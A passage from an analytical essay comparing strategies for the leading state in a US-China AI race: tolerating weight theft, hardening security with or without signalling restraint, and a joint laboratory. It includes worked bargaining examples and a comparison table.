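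Building these defences takes time, and a state that expects its strike to fail next year has a reason to strike this year. Even after they were finished, the trailing state would fear domination as much as before, so it might attack a softer target, such as the chip factories in Taiwan. A leading state that nobody could stop would also have less reason to slow its AI development.

### Hardening with restraint

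Patell and Guest propose restraint as a way to reduce the fear of domination. The United States would keep its lead but show that it would not engage in "trampling", their term for using powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. The reassurance only has to make waiting look better than war until the rival catches up or gains some other advantage.

The commitment problem makes even that difficult, because a damaged reputation or a large fine may no longer matter to a leader that AI has made far stronger. The people in charge may also change, or change their minds. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival that believes the present government is restrained will still attack if the chance of a later turn to aggression exceeds the rival's loss from war divided by its loss from being dominated. If those losses are 25 and 100, the rival will attack when the chance exceeds 25%. Suppose each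 American election had a 10% chance of bringing an aggressive government to power. The chance of at least one such government would be 19% over two elections and 27% over three, so the third election would push the risk above the rival's threshold.

A leader can't prove that it is peaceful by spending money, whether up front or every year. An aggressive leader would spend as much as a peaceful one, because it gains even more from avoiding an attack: it also keeps its chance to dominate later. A useful measure has to impose a large loss on a leader that breaks its promise to stay peaceful, or make breaking it impossible.

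The measures that need no new technology are mostly diplomatic and legal. Public pledges and regular talks are easy to arrange, but they are weak evidence of peaceful intent by themselves, since American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike and close the loopholes that let a president hide covert action from most of its members indefinitely. The Pentagon could stop using a waiver that restricts reports on its most secret programmes to a few committee leaders and staff, at least for weapons developed with AI. Presidents could also appoint people with a record of restraint to key posts.

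These legal changes would make the government somewhat slower and less secretive, and Congress has struggled to pass similar ones. None of the war powers bills from 2014, 2021 and 2023 that Patell and Guest cite became law. The changes would also need careful wording. The 2014 bill defined a significant conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, which could exclude a first strike that autonomous weapons carried out in hours without any troops.

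American developers could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. Patell and Guest think this commitment would have some value as a signal even if it were fairly easy to get around. Nobody can yet make models refuse requests reliably, so it would not be a guarantee. Even a model that never helped design a weapon might do scientific research that people could use to make one. Limits built into the chips could be stronger, but might take several years to develop.

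Patell and Guest expect none of these measures to be enough alone, but think several together might be. For harder cases, they count among the more promising signals a deposit that the United States would lose if it broke its word. The United States could keep many AI chips in a country over which it had little control, use them remotely, and forfeit them if it attacked. They also describe weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, and a mechanism that would cut the power to important military data centres if the United States struck first. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a partial precedent, because a complaint would bring back UN sanctions automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

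All three ideas would require giving up some control over national defence. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would agree to this today, and far from obvious that it should. The deposit would also conflict with hardening, because to run its best models on chips abroad, the United States would have to put the weights in buildings that another government could enter.

Agreed inspections would make American restraint easier to believe, but the rival would have to check that the American models it knew about were harmless and that there were no others. The second check might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States. Both checks become harder if the United States is hiding its methods from thieves, as Patell and Guest point out, so tighter security makes restraint harder to prove.

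Delaney doubts that the United States could say or do anything in advance that would bind it once it had a decisive advantage, though he thinks commitments might help at the margin. He also notes that the United States might not want to crush China even if it could, because a confrontation would divert resources from rapid growth and sacrifice the gains from trade.

Attempts to reassure a rival can also alarm it. New rules for weapons developed with AI might lead the rival to think that such weapons are close. Patell and Guest think the benefits of their proposed changes to secret weapons programmes probably outweigh this risk, since a new rule is only weak evidence that its author is near a decisive advantage.

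Mazarr wants the United States and China to pledge formally not to attack each other's AI projects. Patell and Guest's measures would mainly reduce the trailing state's preventive motive, while this pledge would also reduce each side's fear that the other was about to strike. Mazarr doesn't expect the two countries to trust such pledges by themselves, so he would back them with better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and above all resilience.

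### Sharing the model openly

Sharing models could give the trailing state what it would otherwise steal. The leader could also choose who receives a model and agree with the recipient on how to guard it. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) starts from the fact that a model, unlike a missile, costs almost nothing to copy. If the leader shared every new model with its rival, neither would gain a decisive advantage from having the best one.

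Disarmament would probably be harder to achieve, because a country that gives up missiles can spend the money on schools and hospitals, whereas a country that gives up frontier AI also loses its civilian benefits. But a simple promise by each state to share its models would not be credible, because either could secretly build a better model and hand over a worse one.

Goldstein and Salib propose making the shared model the best in the world. The two countries would merge two of their leading companies, perhaps OpenAI and DeepSeek, and offer the highest pay to attract the best researchers from both. Both governments would put their AI investment into the joint laboratory, which could soon have the world's largest stock of chips. The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it separately for each country. A state that withheld its work would gain little, because it would be unlikely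 to outdo the laboratory.

The two countries would also split the computing power for running models roughly equally, because a state with 10,000 times fewer copies of the same model would still be far behind. If the United States has about 16 times as much of this computing power as China, the same ratio as for AI computing overall, an equal split would require it to give up nearly half of what it has.

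The proposal is vulnerable if one state cheats, because a secret project could add its own improvements to everything the joint laboratory had discovered. If AI systems were already speeding up research, a small hidden improvement could grow into a large lead. Patell and Guest's warning about undisclosed systems applies here too. The laboratory would also have to stay ahead of every private company that had not joined it.

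A breakdown of the laboratory would also be dangerous. Both states would leave with the same model, but the one with more chips on its territory would start to pull ahead. The other might then face the sudden shift in power that the laboratory had prevented.

The proposal differs sharply from American policy advice. CNAS wants Washington to ensure that American technology and resources do not aid China's AI development. It also sees better prospects for diplomacy since the two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Such talks could support a pledge by the two countries not to attack each other's projects long before they could support a merger of OpenAI and DeepSeek.

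### How the four compare

The table gives a judgement of how each policy would work, based on the arguments above. Nobody has measured these effects.

| Policy | Trailing state's motive to strike | Leader's motive to strike | Pace of the race | Chance of a misread signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerate theft | Lower while it can count on the next theft | Higher, especially late in the race | Probably faster as the lead shrinks | High, because the leader may not know how close its rival is |
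| Harden and say nothing | Higher, unless a strike would probably fail | Low | Unclear: the leader has more time, but its rival has more reason to hurry | High, because the rival has to guess at the purpose |
| Harden and show restraint | Lower than with silence, if the rival believes any of it | Low | Slower if the leader spends its lead on safety | Moderate, since new rules may look like news of new weapons |
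| Share through a joint laboratory | Lowest, if it trusts that there is no secret project | Low, if it accepts parity | Slowest, if the laboratory replaces the race | Low until one side suspects the other of cheating |

A joint laboratory would leave both states least willing to strike if both joined it and stayed, but it requires more trust than they have. Of the policies the leading state could adopt alone, hardening with restraint looks best. It is better than tolerating theft mainly because it gives that state no new reason to attack.

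Restraint would only have to be partly convincing. In the worked example, if it cut the rival's estimate of the chance of domination from 60% to 40%, the rival's expected loss would fall to 40. If protecting the data centres also halved the chance of a successful strike to 25%, the rival's motive to strike would be 10, the same as after a theft, and the leader's would be zero instead of 20. Without restraint, protection would have to cut the chance of success to about 17% to bring the rival's motive down to 10.

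Tolerating theft could still be the better policy if the rival did not believe the leader's promises and the leader could not protect its data centres in time. The leader would also have to accept parity with the rival and the risk that others might steal the weights too.

### When to harden

A leader that decides to harden its security would probably alarm its rival less by starting early, while its lead is small, than by hardening suddenly during rapid progress. This is an inference from the bargaining models described earlier, and Delaney, Mazarr, and Patell and Guest do not argue it. Delaney does recommend that those who want the United States to race should harden data centres in advance, but his reason is that the work may later need to go underground.

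If the leading state tightened security early, distillation could still partly make up for its rival's lost access, and the rival would have less reason to suspect a breakthrough. If new paperwork for secret weapons programmes can suggest that something is coming, cutting a laboratory off from outside networks overnight would suggest it much more strongly. Delaney notes that a leader could expand its computing power so gradually that its rival never saw a clear moment to intervene, and it could probably tighten security in the same way. Now may be a good time to start, because according to Mazarr, most reports agree that Chinese experts do not yet see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching.

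But early hardening may leave the trailing state further behind when progress speeds up. Suppose regular theft would have kept it six months behind, and after hardening the gap grows by a month every quarter. Two years later it is 14 months behind. If the leader had waited until then to harden, its rival would have been only six months behind but would have lost access at the most frightening moment. Losing access early leaves the rival weaker, though it has two years to improve its own research and nuclear defences, and both governments have that time to negotiate. Early hardening is therefore safer only if the two governments use those years.

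Waiting also has a practical drawback. If Aschenbrenner is right that strong defences take years to build, a leader that starts building them only once progress is rapid will alarm its rival while its own weights are still easy to steal.
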